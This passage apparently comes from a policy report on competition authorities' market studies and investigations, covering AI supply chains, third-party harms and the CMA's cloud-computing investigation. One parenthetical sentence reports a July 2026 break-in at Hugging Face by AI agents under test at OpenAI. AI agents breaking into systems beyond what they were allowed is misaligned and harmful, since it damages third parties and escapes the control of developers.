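# Competition authorities' market investigations and the external risks of AI

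## Market studies, market investigations and the AI supply chain

A competition authority is a public body that enforces the law protecting competition between firms. In the United Kingdom the main one is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The United States has two, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, and in the European Union the European Commission shares the work with national authorities. Much of their work is enforcement against cartels, in which rivals agree to fix prices or divide up customers, and against abuse of dominance, in which a firm with great market power uses it to shut out competitors or exploit customers. They also review mergers, and can try to stop a deal or attach conditions to it.

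All of this starts from particular firms that the authority suspects of an offence or that want to merge. Cases can be slow. According to the CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026), the authority opened an investigation in May 2022 into Google's conduct in the technology that matches advertisers with websites. In September 2024 it provisionally found that Google had abused dominant positions by favouring its own ad exchange, and by June 2026 it was still considering its next steps. Even a case that ends without a verdict needs a suspicion to begin. In December 2025 the energy regulator Ofgem accepted promises from SGN, a gas network company it suspected of breaking the law, and closed the case without deciding whether SGN had done so.

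A competition authority can open a market-wide inquiry without suspecting any particular firm of wrongdoing. It examines how well the market works, including who sells in it, why customers do or don't switch, and what keeps new firms out. The type of inquiry determines what the authority can do with its findings.

A market study is an inquiry into how a market works that ends in findings or recommendations. The authority can publish these and press the government, a regulator or the firms to act, but the study gives it no power to order anything. A market investigation is a market-wide inquiry after which the authority can order remedies (measures to correct the harm it found) without finding that any firm broke the law. Official names don't reliably show which kind an inquiry is, since "sector inquiry", "market analysis" and "fact-finding investigation" are mostly names for market studies.

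### What each tool allows

The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 provides for both market studies and market investigations, and the CMA normally uses a study to decide whether to open an investigation. Of the two, the European Commission and the FTC have only the equivalent of the market study, which produces a report.

| Tool | Trigger | Information powers | Remedies | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
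| UK market study | The CMA decides to examine a market; no suspected offence | Compulsory requests for documents and data once the CMA publishes a formal notice, with fines for refusal | No orders; recommendations, voluntary undertakings from firms, or a reference for a market investigation | 12 months; any proposal to refer the market is due within six |
| UK market investigation | Reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of the market harms competition | Compulsory requests for documents, data and testimony, with fines for refusal | Orders or binding undertakings, up to the forced sale of a business | 18 months, extendable by six; then six months to put remedies in place, extendable by four |
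| EU sector inquiry (Article 17, Regulation 1/2003) | Trade patterns, rigid prices or other circumstances suggest a restriction of competition | Compulsory requests and inspections of business premises, with fines | None; the Commission may publish a report and open separate cases against firms | None |
| US study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act | The FTC decides to study an industry; it needs no law-enforcement purpose | Orders to companies to file special reports and answer written questions | None; the FTC may publish a report and recommend legislation | None |

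The FTC and the CMA therefore both have strong powers to gather information. A company that receives a section 6(b) order from the FTC has to answer it, much as a company in a UK market investigation has to answer the CMA. Unlike the CMA, the FTC must then bring a separate lawsuit or make a rule if it wants anyone to change their conduct.

The forced sale in the table has precedents. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, ordered the airport operator BAA to sell Gatwick, Stansted and one of its two large Scottish airports because they could have competed for airlines and passengers under separate owners. It did not accuse BAA of any offence. *Market investigation tools* (2026), by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, gives a less dramatic example from retail banking. The CMA found that customers rarely compared or changed their current accounts, so many banks had little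 reason to compete hard for them. No cartel or abuse case could have dealt with this, because customer inertia is not an offence by a bank.

Snoep (2026), in *Contribution of Martijn Snoep to the European Parliament’s working group*, argued for action at EU level to close what lawyers call the enforcement gap. Speaking as head of the Dutch competition authority, he pointed to markets where competition is weak because of a handful of large sellers or practices that no rule forbids. The remedies would be forward-looking, without fines or liability. His examples were duties to give access or information, and orders that make it easier for customers to switch.

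Some industry bodies object that existing competition law and sector regulation are sufficient, and that investigations lasting several years burden firms and leave them uncertain about what will follow. The second objection deserves more weight, because an investigation can end in an order to sell part of a business even if the firm broke no rule and had none to consult beforehand. The first is less convincing in cases like BAA, where it is hard to see which existing rule would have solved the problem.

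By 2025, on Copenhagen Economics' count, seven European authorities had a market investigation tool or something close to it.

| Country | In force | What has to be suspected | Investigations by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2003 | Features of a market that harm competition | At least 21, in many sectors |
| Greece | 2011 | A lack of effective competition that ordinary competition law cannot cure | Construction, press distribution, fuel |
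| Iceland | 2013 | Circumstances or conduct that limit competition to the detriment of the public interest | Fuel |
| Germany | 2023 | Circumstances suggesting restricted or distorted competition | Wholesale fuel, waste management |
| Italy | 2024 | Trade developments, prices or other circumstances suggesting the same | Air passenger transport, agricultural supply, school publishing |
| Denmark | 2024 | Signs of conditions that weaken effective competition | Private insurance |
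| Norway | 2025 | Signs that competition is, or may become, significantly restricted | None |

The German and Italian entries give the test for the sector inquiry that must come before any remedies. In all seven countries, the authority can require information from companies and then impose remedies on their behaviour and, in some countries, on the structure of the market. There is no common deadline. German law sets a target of 18 months for the inquiry and another 18 for any orders, and it allows break-ups only as a last resort and only against the most powerful firms. The count of seven is slightly uncertain because Snoep also named Hungary, which is not on the consultancy's list.

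It matters for AI that the table lists only ten investigations outside the UK and that none of them concerned a digital market. The three Italian investigations and the Danish one were still open in January 2026. Only the CMA has used a tool of this kind to examine advertising technology, mobile ecosystems or cloud computing. Its report for the year to March 2026 records one market investigation, into cloud computing, in the sectors it shares with other regulators. The British procedure may also change, because in January 2026 the government proposed merging the study and the investigation into one. Copenhagen Economics doubts that the CMA will keep using market studies for digital markets, now that the UK and the EU each have a separate regime of conduct rules for the largest digital firms.

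### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

An EU market investigation tool would have more influence over AI companies than any national one because the EU market is larger. The Commission considered a "New Competition Tool" in 2020, mainly for digital markets, but shelved it in favour of the Digital Markets Act, which places fixed obligations on large platforms the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Commission is now rewriting Regulation 1/2003, which sets out how it investigates and decides competition cases, and this might seem like an opportunity to bring the tool back.

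The European Commission's *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), the call for evidence that opened the revision process in July 2025, lists many possible changes but no power to impose remedies on a market where nobody has broken the law. Most of the changes concern how the Commission handles cases under the existing prohibitions on anti-competitive agreements (Article 101 of the EU treaty) and abuse of dominance (Article 102). The Commission would gain power to order firms to preserve evidence, to inspect business records wherever a firm stores them, and to summon people for questioning. It could impose interim measures faster and set deadlines for firms that offer commitments. Lawyers would get access to confidential files on different terms, and complainants might lose their right to a formal rejection decision.

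The revision is based on Article 103 of the treaty, which exists to give effect to the two prohibitions. For its 2020 tool, the Commission had planned to add Article 114, the general power to harmonise national laws for the single market. This also suggests that an investigation power with remedies would probably need more than an extra paragraph in the present text.

The remaining options concern national laws, and one of them could narrow what member states can do. EU law lets them apply stricter national rules than Article 102 to the conduct of single firms, and the Commission asked whether to end that freedom or to coordinate its use better. Ending it might cause problems for national investigation tools whenever a remedy binds one company. The European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), a set of slides for member-state officials, reports 82 submissions, 21 of them from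 national competition authorities, and no overall support for abolishing the stricter national laws.

The same slides show a formal proposal planned for the third quarter of 2026 and adoption by the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, in 2027 or 2028. The Commission's web page on the project, also titled *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, lists the consultation results and a December 2025 workshop but no proposal, and the Commission does not seem to have published one by early October 2026. The options were preliminary, so the proposal could still differ from them.

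In its annual resolution on *Competition policy* (2026), adopted in July, the European Parliament called on the Commission to introduce an EU-wide tool for market failures that Articles 101 and 102 cannot tackle effectively. Parliament took up a proposal from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness and noted that similar national tools already work. The resolution does not bind the Commission, which alone can propose the law.

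The term "market investigation" can also mislead, because the Digital Markets Act uses it for a different procedure. Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act* mentions one, opened in November 2025, into whether Amazon and Microsoft should count as gatekeepers for their cloud services. The Commission uses this procedure to decide whether a firm falls under an existing rulebook, and cannot use it to study the cloud market and write remedies to fit what it finds.

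### The AI supply chain

An AI product depends on a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia leads the design of accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced designs, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that each accelerator needs. Data-centre operators install the chips in racks of servers, which need networking equipment and a lot of electricity. Cloud providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy that compute to build foundation models, large general-purpose models that support applications such as chatbots, coding assistants and customer-service software.

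The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries, identifies several traits of the hardware and cloud end of this chain that are relevant to competition. Each level often has only a few suppliers, and entry is hard. Firms increasingly operate at more than one level. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications. Companies also hold stakes in one another and form investment partnerships. Governments intervene heavily, with public money and trade barriers. Innovation is fast, and demand often exceeds supply.

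Part of that description matches the markets that authorities have investigated before. Copenhagen Economics lists high concentration, high barriers to entry and vertical integration (one firm operating at successive levels of a chain) among the warning signs it draws from earlier investigations. The rest fits less well. A shortage of accelerators may reflect a lack of rivals or a lack of factories, and an authority has an obvious remedy only for the first. Export controls and subsidies come from governments, which a competition authority can only advise. The market also changes so quickly that customers may have stopped using the products under study by the time an investigation of 18 months or more ends.

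The OECD describes enforcement in AI compute among its members as limited so far, with some investigations under way. It mostly suggests technical expertise inside the authorities, merger control flexible enough to cover partnerships and purchases of young rivals, and advocacy for public compute.

### External costs and third parties

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost of a transaction that falls on someone who is neither its buyer nor its seller. Suppose a service costs £6 to supply, sells for £8 and is worth £10 to the buyer. Each side gains £2. If the sale also does £5 of damage to other people, society as a whole is £1 worse off, yet buyer and seller both still want the deal. The people who bear the £5 are third parties: they feel the effects of a market in which they neither buy nor sell. (In competition procedure "third party" often means something else, a rival or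 customer who takes part in a case against another firm.)

When a water company releases sewage into a river, the harm falls partly on swimmers and anglers downstream, who may not be its customers. A British lawsuit shows how a competition claim can concern pollution without addressing that harm. The CMA report describes a claim that six water companies abused dominant positions by understating how often they polluted. The claimant sued for household customers, who she said had paid too much as a result. The Competition Appeal Tribunal, the specialist court for such claims, held that the Water Industry Act 1991 excluded the case, and she appealed. Even a complete victory would have compensated customers only for their bills, and swimmers would have received nothing for the pollution.

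For an AI example, take a company that sells voice-cloning software to a fraudster, who uses it to imitate a man's daughter on the telephone and empties his savings account. The company made a sale and the fraudster got a product that worked. The father was in neither position. (The term also fits, a little loosely, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing, though there the harm came from a developer's own tests and not from a sale.)

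Economists usually treat losses caused by price changes separately from other external harms. If new data centres push up the price of electricity, households pay more, but power companies receive what the households lose. A competition authority can also at least consider those households as buyers in the electricity market, whereas the father is not a buyer in any relevant market.

The first question is whether these powers can address concentration in AI at all. That depends on whether an authority with the power to impose remedies has jurisdiction over the relevant firms, whether the scarcity it finds results from a failure of competition, and whether its orders come soon enough to make a difference.

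The second is whose harm counts. Every trigger in the two tables that sets a substantive test refers to competition. Only Iceland's mentions the public interest, and it also requires a restriction of competition first. If voice-cloning firms competed fiercely on price and quality and satisfied all their customers, but sold to many fraudsters, an authority would have no grounds to intervene under the wording of those tests.

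## What AI market studies found when they could only report

Competition authorities began their work on AI with inquiries in which they could publish findings but not issue orders. The CMA reviewed foundation models in 2023 and 2024, the FTC studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and authorities in France, Türkiye and elsewhere opened their own inquiries. The authorities largely agree about where a few firms might gain too much power, but examples of companies changing their behaviour because of the reports are hard to find.

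### The CMA's review of foundation models

The review that the CMA launched on 4 May 2023 was not a formal market study. The CMA said at the time that it was acting under section 5 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which gives it a general function of collecting information relevant to its work. Lawyers at Akin Gump explained in Mondaq's *UK CMA Review of Competition and Consumer Protection Considerations in Artificial Intelligence* that, unless the CMA published a formal market study notice, it faced no statutory time limit and could not use its main powers to compel information.

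The CMA could not compel companies to provide information, so they could decline to share their contracts. It planned short information requests and meetings, and by September 2023 it had heard from more than 70 developers, businesses, consumer groups, academics and others. Because the review was informal, the CMA also did not face the deadline of a formal study and never had to decide whether foundation models warranted a market investigation.

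The CMA published the first findings in September 2023, in *AI Foundation Models*. AI chips were scarce, and most developers got their compute through an agreement with a cloud provider. The CMA heard concerns that larger companies were given priority. It cited estimates that the computing cost $4 million for Meta's LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training), and $100 million for a model with 530 billion.

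The CMA could not tell whether developers would keep needing larger models. If they did, only rich firms and firms with a cloud partner might be able to compete at the top. If smaller models proved good enough, entry might stay cheap. A university team, for example, had built Alpaca for $600 by adapting a leaked copy of LLaMA. At the time, the CMA saw lively competition among model developers, and businesses building on the models told it they could switch models fairly easily.

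Most of the CMA's conclusions were therefore conditional. It said the market would probably develop well if developers could get compute on fair terms, and that it would be concerned if anyone unduly restricted their access. In a market investigation, it would have had to decide whether there was an adverse effect on competition, the finding that allows it to order remedies, but here it could leave that question open.

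The CMA also proposed principles for the industry, which it updated in April 2024.

| Principle | What the CMA wants |
|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, compute and expertise without undue restriction |
| Diversity | Several kinds of model, ways of releasing them and business models survive |
| Choice | Businesses and consumers can switch without being stuck with one provider |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive bundling, tying or favouring of a firm's own products |
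| Transparency | Customers know enough about the benefits and risks of AI products |
| Accountability | Every firm in the chain takes responsibility for what it controls |

Firms face no penalty for breaching the principles alone. The CMA urged firms to follow them, but it could only act against a firm that refused if its existing powers also covered the firm's conduct.

### Three risks and a web of partnerships

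By April 2024 the CMA was more worried, even though the number of known foundation models had roughly doubled in the meantime, from about 160 to more than 330. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, said in a speech that the CMA had started out curious and now had "real concerns". Its strongest concerns, set out in *AI Foundation Models* (2024), were about large companies. Some supply developers with compute, some own the products through which people reach a model, and several do both.

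One risk was that a firm controlling compute, data or expertise would restrict other developers' access to these inputs. For example, a company that runs both a cloud service and a search engine might rent servers to a developer whose chatbot people use instead of the search engine. The company could then protect its search business by offering that developer less capacity or worse terms. The CMA thought the largest technology firms might be able to do this because they hold these inputs, and might have an incentive to because AI could disrupt markets where they are already powerful.

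Powerful firms could also steer customers towards their own or their partners' models. Microsoft was building its Copilot assistant into Office, Windows and the Bing search engine. Many customers will like the convenience, but an independent developer with a better model may struggle to reach customers whose word processor already includes one.

The remaining risk was that partnerships would extend this power to companies the large firms do not own. The CMA identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. The count doesn't establish that any of them did harm. Partnerships in the sector range from equity investments to agreements to supply compute or distribute a model, and the CMA accepted that some may be essential to an independent developer's success. It said it would worry more where a partner controlled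 a critical input, where the model was highly capable, or where one firm gained influence over the other's plans. It also suspected that companies had structured some deals to avoid merger control.

The CMA's review was weakest on chips. At the launch, the CMA ruled out a detailed assessment of the supply of advanced chips. Both of the review's main reports described accelerators as scarce, and in April 2024 the CMA promised to examine competition in accelerators during the next phase. But in December 2025 the review's web page still listed no report later than April 2024, so it seems the CMA never published the promised assessment as part of the review.

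### How the CMA dealt with safety

The CMA said in its launch document, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), that the review would not focus on artificial general intelligence, wider questions of alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), jobs, privacy or intellectual property. In the foreword, Cardell and the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, listed safety, security, privacy, copyright and human rights among the issues AI had raised, and added: "These issues are being considered by other regulators and Government." The CMA repeated that sentence in its September report.

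The CMA still considered safety in its review, as a matter of product quality and consumer protection. It treated accuracy, reliability and safety as qualities developers could compete on if customers had enough information to compare them. It looked at false answers, manipulative chatbots, fake reviews, phishing and deepfakes because they could mislead consumers.

In 2024 the CMA added that if finance, healthcare and defence all come to depend on a handful of AI companies, a failure at one company could hurt patients or bank customers who had never dealt with it. This point about resilience is probably the closest the review came to discussing an external cost, and the CMA reached it through its interest in having several suppliers.

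The CMA has to stay within its remit, so it was reasonable to leave wider safety questions to others. But this left a gap in the analysis of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. The CMA wanted some frontier models to be open because this lets more firms enter and gives customers more choice. It acknowledged in one sentence that unconstrained use of open models could raise safety concerns, but didn't try to weigh those concerns against the benefits. A government deciding whether to encourage open release would need to know about both, and the CMA's analysis covered only the effects on competition.

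The division of labour also works only if another body takes on the rest. In its AI white paper of March 2023, the UK government had asked existing regulators, including the CMA, to support AI in line with five principles, the first being safety, security and robustness. Two months later, the CMA pointed to other regulators and back to the government. Privacy has its own regulator, so this causes little trouble there. It is less clear who was supposed to handle risks from the most capable models.

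### The FTC's study of cloud partnerships

The FTC used stronger powers than the CMA was using, and studied a narrower subject. In January 2024 its commissioners voted 3–0 to send compulsory orders under section 6(b) to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had 45 days to respond. The orders covered three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC asked about the agreements and the reasons for them, decisions about new products, oversight rights, and the topics of the partners' regular meetings.

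A year later, the FTC's technology staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to the FTC, the partnerships included more than $20 billion of investment. All three cloud companies were also developing their own AI models, so each was financing a developer that might compete with it. The law firm Troutman (2025) noted that the report contained details about the deals that had not been public before. Access to such details is the main advantage of a compulsory study. Although the CMA had mapped many more partnerships, the FTC could demand the contracts.

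The FTC reported that the cloud companies kept rights to equity and a share of revenue, and gained certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. An exclusivity clause can stop a developer from buying compute from another cloud or selling its models through one. The staff also described commitments that required developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. Much of the money would then return to the cloud company as revenue, and rival clouds would have less of the developer's business to compete for.

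The staff named three areas to watch, which the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* summarises:

- Partnerships could affect access to compute and engineering talent. Capacity that a cloud company reserves for its partner is not available to other developers.
- They could make it more expensive for a developer to leave, because of its contract or because it has built its systems around one company's technology.
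- They give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others cannot get. A developer may have to tell its supplier how much computing its next model needs, and the supplier may be training a rival model.

All three are possibilities, and the staff did not claim that any of them had already reduced competition. The staff stated that the views were their own, not necessarily the Commission's, and that they had not assessed whether anyone had acted illegally. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, issued a statement that Troutman cites as partly concurring and partly dissenting.

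Safety is not among the three areas. The FTC's stated interest was competition, though its questions about product releases and oversight rights could also have produced evidence about how partners decide whether a model is safe to launch. It has since looked at safety separately, in a 2025 study of chatbots and a 2026 inquiry.

### Inquiries in other countries

France has published the longest series. Malloch, Green and Rudra's *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI* lists opinions on cloud computing in June 2023 and generative AI in June 2024, a study of AI's energy use and environmental impact in December 2025, and, in July 2026, an opinion on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as shopping for a user. When the Autorité de la concurrence opened the inquiry into agents, its *Conversational agents* (2026) set a narrow scope that included online shopping but excluded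 the relationship between chatbots and search engines.

The energy study is the most interesting of the four because pollution is a textbook external cost. The French authority approached it through the competition issues around it. Such a study can deal with environmental harm where it affects how firms compete, for instance if customers start to choose models that use less electricity, but this is different from measuring the damage to people who live near a power station.

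The Turkish Competition Authority opened a sector inquiry into AI on 7 April 2026. As described in *Competition Authority Launched Sector Inquiry on AI* (2026), the inquiry covers the whole chain from infrastructure to applications, including access to data and computing power and the ties between large technology firms and smaller innovators. The authority's concerns closely resemble the CMA's: self-preferencing, tying, and customers who find it hard to leave.

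The Japanese, Korean and Indian authorities also published studies of competition in AI in 2024 and 2025. Another inquiry into competition in AI services began on 21 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission announced inquiry into competition in AI service market* (2026) attributes it to a "Fair Trade Commission", a name that authorities in Japan, Korea and Taiwan share.

| Inquiry | Subject | Place of safety |
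|---|---|---|
| UK review, 2023–24 | Foundation models | Product quality and consumer protection; the CMA left the rest to others |
| US study, 2024–25 | Three cloud partnerships | Not among the staff's areas to watch |
| French opinions, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | Cloud, generative AI, AI agents | Not a subject, as Malloch and colleagues describe them |
| French study, 2025 | Energy and environmental impact | Not a subject, though the study deals with an environmental cost |
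| Turkish inquiry, 2026 | The whole AI supply chain | Absent from the stated aims |

### What changed afterwards

Malloch and colleagues make a reasonable case for inquiries that only report. They argue that these inquiries let authorities learn about a new technology and alert companies to antitrust risks early, without stifling innovation. A company that knows the authority is watching may also drop a restrictive term before anyone orders it to.

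In Britain, the review led to closer merger scrutiny. The CMA had said it would check whether partnerships fell under the merger rules. It and the European Commission then examined several and cleared them all without conditions, but the reviews did make the rules clearer. The OECD recounts that when Microsoft hired key staff from Inflection, an AI developer, and licensed its technology, the CMA decided that such a deal could amount to a merger but found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. The German authority concluded that the same deal fell below its thresholds.

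The clearances may mean that the partnerships were harmless, or that merger control was a poor way to deal with them, since an authority has to show that a deal counts as a merger before it can act on its terms. The CMA had warned that some arrangements might cause problems that merger control could not fix. The cloud investigation, the one British inquiry of the period that could have ended in orders, had started from a separate study by the communications regulator Ofcom.

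A new US administration took office three days after Ferguson's statement. Troutman called the staff report's significance uncertain because enforcement priorities seemed to be shifting.

One relevant contract did change within days of the FTC report. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. OpenAI wanted more compute than one supplier was providing, and it announced a large data-centre venture with other companies on the same day. This commercial reason is enough to explain the change without crediting the FTC.

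A change in conduct is much easier to connect with an authority's action when the authority used a binding power. Malloch and colleagues list several examples from 2026. In June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while its investigation continued. In July it required Google to give competing assistants equally effective access to Android features, and to share search data with rival search engines and chatbots, with deadlines in 2027. The CMA imposed conduct requirements on Google over its use of publishers' content in AI-written search summaries. In April the Italian authority closed consumer-law cases against three AI companies after they promised to be clearer about the risk of false answers.

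The studies may have helped authorities choose some of these targets. The CMA said in 2024 that developments in foundation models would inform how it used its new digital powers, and it later used those powers on AI. The head of India's competition authority told a conference in March 2026 that the authority was ready to act against anti-competitive practices in AI, according to Samaja's *CCI may step in if AI leads to anti-competitive practices* (2026).

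In Türkiye, too, a sector inquiry may have led to enforcement, but the authority could well have opened its case without the inquiry. Two months after opening the inquiry, the authority began a formal investigation of Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp and imposed interim measures, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*. The inquiry had hardly begun by then, and the European Commission acted on access to WhatsApp in the same month.

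## The legal test for harm to competition, applied to cloud computing

The CMA's cloud investigation is the closest that any authority with the power to order changes has come to examining the supply of computing for AI. The CMA could order changes only if it found an adverse effect on competition.

### What the law requires

Under section 134 of the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA must decide whether any feature of a market "prevents, restricts or distorts competition" in the supply or acquisition of goods or services in the UK. If one does, there is an adverse effect on competition. The CMA doesn't have to show that anyone intended the effect, or how much money customers lost. Harm to customers matters at the next stage, when the CMA decides whether to act on its finding.

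Under section 131 of the Enterprise Act 2002, a feature can be:

- the structure of the market or any aspect of it, such as having only two large sellers
- the conduct of firms that sell or buy in the market, even if the conduct takes place in another market
- the conduct of customers

Conduct need not be deliberate and includes a failure to act. Bank customers' failure to compare accounts can be a feature of a market, and so can a software company's failure to make its product work with a rival's. The market must be in the UK, but the Act includes the UK part of a cross-border market, so the test covers an American company's sales to British customers. Since January 2025, an investigation can exclude specified features of a market.

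The standard of proof rises during the process. To open an investigation, the CMA or a sector regulator needs only "reasonable grounds for suspecting" that a feature harms competition. The Act sets no standard for the final decision, but in practice the CMA uses the balance of probabilities, which means it must think an adverse effect is more likely than not.

The CMA compares the market with a well-functioning one, which usually means the same market without the harmful features. This benchmark is less demanding than the perfect competition of economics textbooks. A well-functioning cloud market would still need expensive data centres and might still have only a few large suppliers, but customers could switch between them more easily.

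In an abuse of dominance case, by contrast, the authority has to show that a firm is dominant, meaning that it can behave largely independently of its competitors and customers, and that it abused this position. The courts generally presume dominance when a firm has at least half of a market, and findings below 40% are rare. A firm that loses may have to pay a fine and compensate its victims. A market investigation requires neither dominance nor abuse. This made a large difference in cloud computing, where neither of the two leading firms had half the market in the final decision.

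### From Ofcom's study to the CMA's decision

Ofcom opened its study of the cloud market on 6 October 2022, less than two months before the launch of ChatGPT. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* valued the UK market at £7.0–7.5 billion in 2022 and put the combined share of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft at 70–80%. Computer Weekly's *The CMA anti-trust investigation into AWS and Microsoft explained* reports that Ofcom referred the market to the CMA on 5 October 2023, despite opposition from both companies.

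A group of four CMA panel members, chaired by Kip Meek, ran the investigation. The timetable on the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* web page shows that the group set out its initial theories within two weeks and published customer research and working papers in May and June 2024. In September it extended the deadline by four months. It published provisional findings on 28 January 2025 and its final decision on 31 July, four days before the deadline. The process, including Ofcom's study, took almost three years.

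### The market and its leaders

The group examined two types of service. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of basic computing resources such as processing and storage. Platform as a service (PaaS) gives customers tools for building and running their own software on that infrastructure. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), the summary of the final decision, reports that UK customers' spending on the two grew by almost 30% a year, from £3.8 billion in 2020 to £10.5 billion in 2024.

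| Provider | Share of IaaS, 2024 | Share of PaaS, 2024 | Change since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% | Up in IaaS, slightly up in PaaS |
| AWS | 30–40% | 10–20% | Down in IaaS, stable in PaaS |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% | Up |

The CMA publishes ranges to protect confidential figures. In January it had put AWS higher, at 40–50% of IaaS, according to Lewis Silkin's *Tomorrow's outlook cloudy with a chance of savings* (2025). The provisional report, the CMA's *Cloud infrastructure services* (2025), gave shares for the UK up to 2023, whereas the final decision defined markets covering the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). The lower figure in the final decision therefore does not show that AWS suddenly lost customers. For the UK alone, the final decision still gives the two leaders 60–80% of combined IaaS and PaaS revenue.

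A company's market share depends on what counts as its competition. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025) reports AWS's complaint that the group had disregarded strong competition across IT services. If servers that businesses run in their own buildings belonged in the same market, AWS's share would be much smaller. But customers told the group that cloud services had advantages over their own servers, and they were moving more of their work to the cloud each year. A business that has already moved is unlikely to start buying servers again if its cloud bill rises by a few per cent.

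The group also checked whether the leaders were likely to keep their positions. It looked at providers' capacity, where new revenue was going and whom new customers chose, and concluded that the concentration would probably last. Many smaller companies sell PaaS, but they depend on other companies' infrastructure, so the group thought they put little competitive pressure on those companies.

### Were the profits too high?

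High profits can be a sign of weak competition, but only if they last. If cloud providers earn more than investors require for the risk, other companies should enter or expand and push prices down. The group therefore compared the return on capital employed (operating profit divided by the capital used in the business) with the cost of capital (the return investors require).

The CMA's *Appendix E* sets out the calculation. AWS and Microsoft have very little long-term debt, so the group treated the cost of capital as the return that shareholders require:

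cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × (market return − risk-free rate)

Beta (β) measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market as a whole. Because the group measured profits before tax, it then divided the result by one minus the tax rate. Suppose the risk-free rate is 3%, the market return 8%, β 1.2 and the tax rate 25%. The cost of equity is 9%, and the company has to earn 12% before tax to provide it. A cloud business that earns £300 million a year on £1 billion of capital would be making £180 million more than its investors require. (These numbers are invented.)

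The firms mainly disputed what counts as capital, because a larger capital base makes the same profit look more ordinary.

| Firm | Objection | The group's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Capital should include cash and marketable securities | These are a way of funding the business and not assets it operates with |
| AWS | Capital should include goodwill, brand value and other intangible assets | AWS had not shown that it incurred extra costs to create separate, identifiable assets |
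| Microsoft | Accounting changes that gave equipment a longer life had inflated profits | A longer life also raises the recorded value of capital, so the effect on returns is small |
| Microsoft | Capital should include the full historical cost of building Azure, its cloud service | Equipment that reached the end of its life before 2018 is no longer in use, and the calculation leaves out its past earnings too |

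The group had good reason to be careful with goodwill, the part of a takeover price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. A buyer may pay extra for a company because it expects to charge high prices. Counting the extra as capital would make the resulting profits look normal.

AWS's wider point about intangible assets is stronger. Much of what a technology company builds, such as software and engineering knowledge, never appears on its balance sheet, so its return on capital can look higher than it is. The group did include some of the intangible assets Microsoft gained when it bought GitHub and Nuance, and tested how far other acquisitions would change the results.

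The data also had limits. The group used worldwide profits because the companies don't run separate British clouds. Microsoft had no operating profit figure for Azure alone, so the group used the figure for the larger division that contains it. Google's cloud business had only started to report profits in 2023, and the group did not calculate its return on capital.

The group concluded that AWS and Microsoft had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for several years. Evidence on prices was less clear, since some had risen and others had fallen. The often-quoted figure of £500 million a year illustrates what UK customers would overpay if prices were 5% above the competitive level, but the group did not estimate the actual overcharge.

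### Why rivals can't grow and customers don't leave

A new IaaS provider has to build data centres and fill them with servers before it has many customers. Most of this cost is sunk, meaning the company can't recover it if the business fails. Larger providers have lower average costs, and customers like being able to buy many services from one provider. The group thought the leaders' heavy investment could benefit customers and still discourage smaller companies from entering the market.

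Fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. This could mean that the rest are happy, so the group had to look at what would happen if customers wanted to leave or to use several providers at once (known in the industry as multi-cloud).

One obstacle is the egress fee, a charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. At an illustrative 5p per gigabyte, a business with 500 terabytes of data would pay £25,000 to move it once. A business that stores data in one cloud and analyses it in another may have to pay repeatedly. The group found that the fees weighed most on smaller customers and on those with a lot of data relative to their total spending. This affects many businesses but only a minority of cloud revenue, since the CMA's *Appendix K* attributes over half of that revenue to the largest 1% of customers.

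The evidence on egress fees had a weakness because the CMA questioned customers before the large providers began waiving the fees for those who were leaving. The CMA's *Appendix N* describes the waiver programmes, including Google's, which gives customers 60 days to switch. These programmes do little for a business that wants to keep using two clouds, and the group still counted egress fees as a barrier.

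The technical obstacles may be harder to remove. Providers offer similar services with different features and interfaces, so a business may have to rewrite software and retrain staff before it can switch providers. Delays in sending data between clouds can also make it impractical to split a system between them. Some of the differences between providers come from innovation, so an order to make every cloud work the same way could prevent useful improvements.

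The group rejected some complaints. Many large customers get a discount from a provider by promising to spend a certain amount, and the group agreed that this affects where they run their software. But it found that rivals could match these discounts and still make a profit, so the agreements did not harm competition in their current form. It also cleared cloud credits, the free usage that large providers offer to attract customers, but warned that they could become a problem if they grew.

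### Microsoft's software licences

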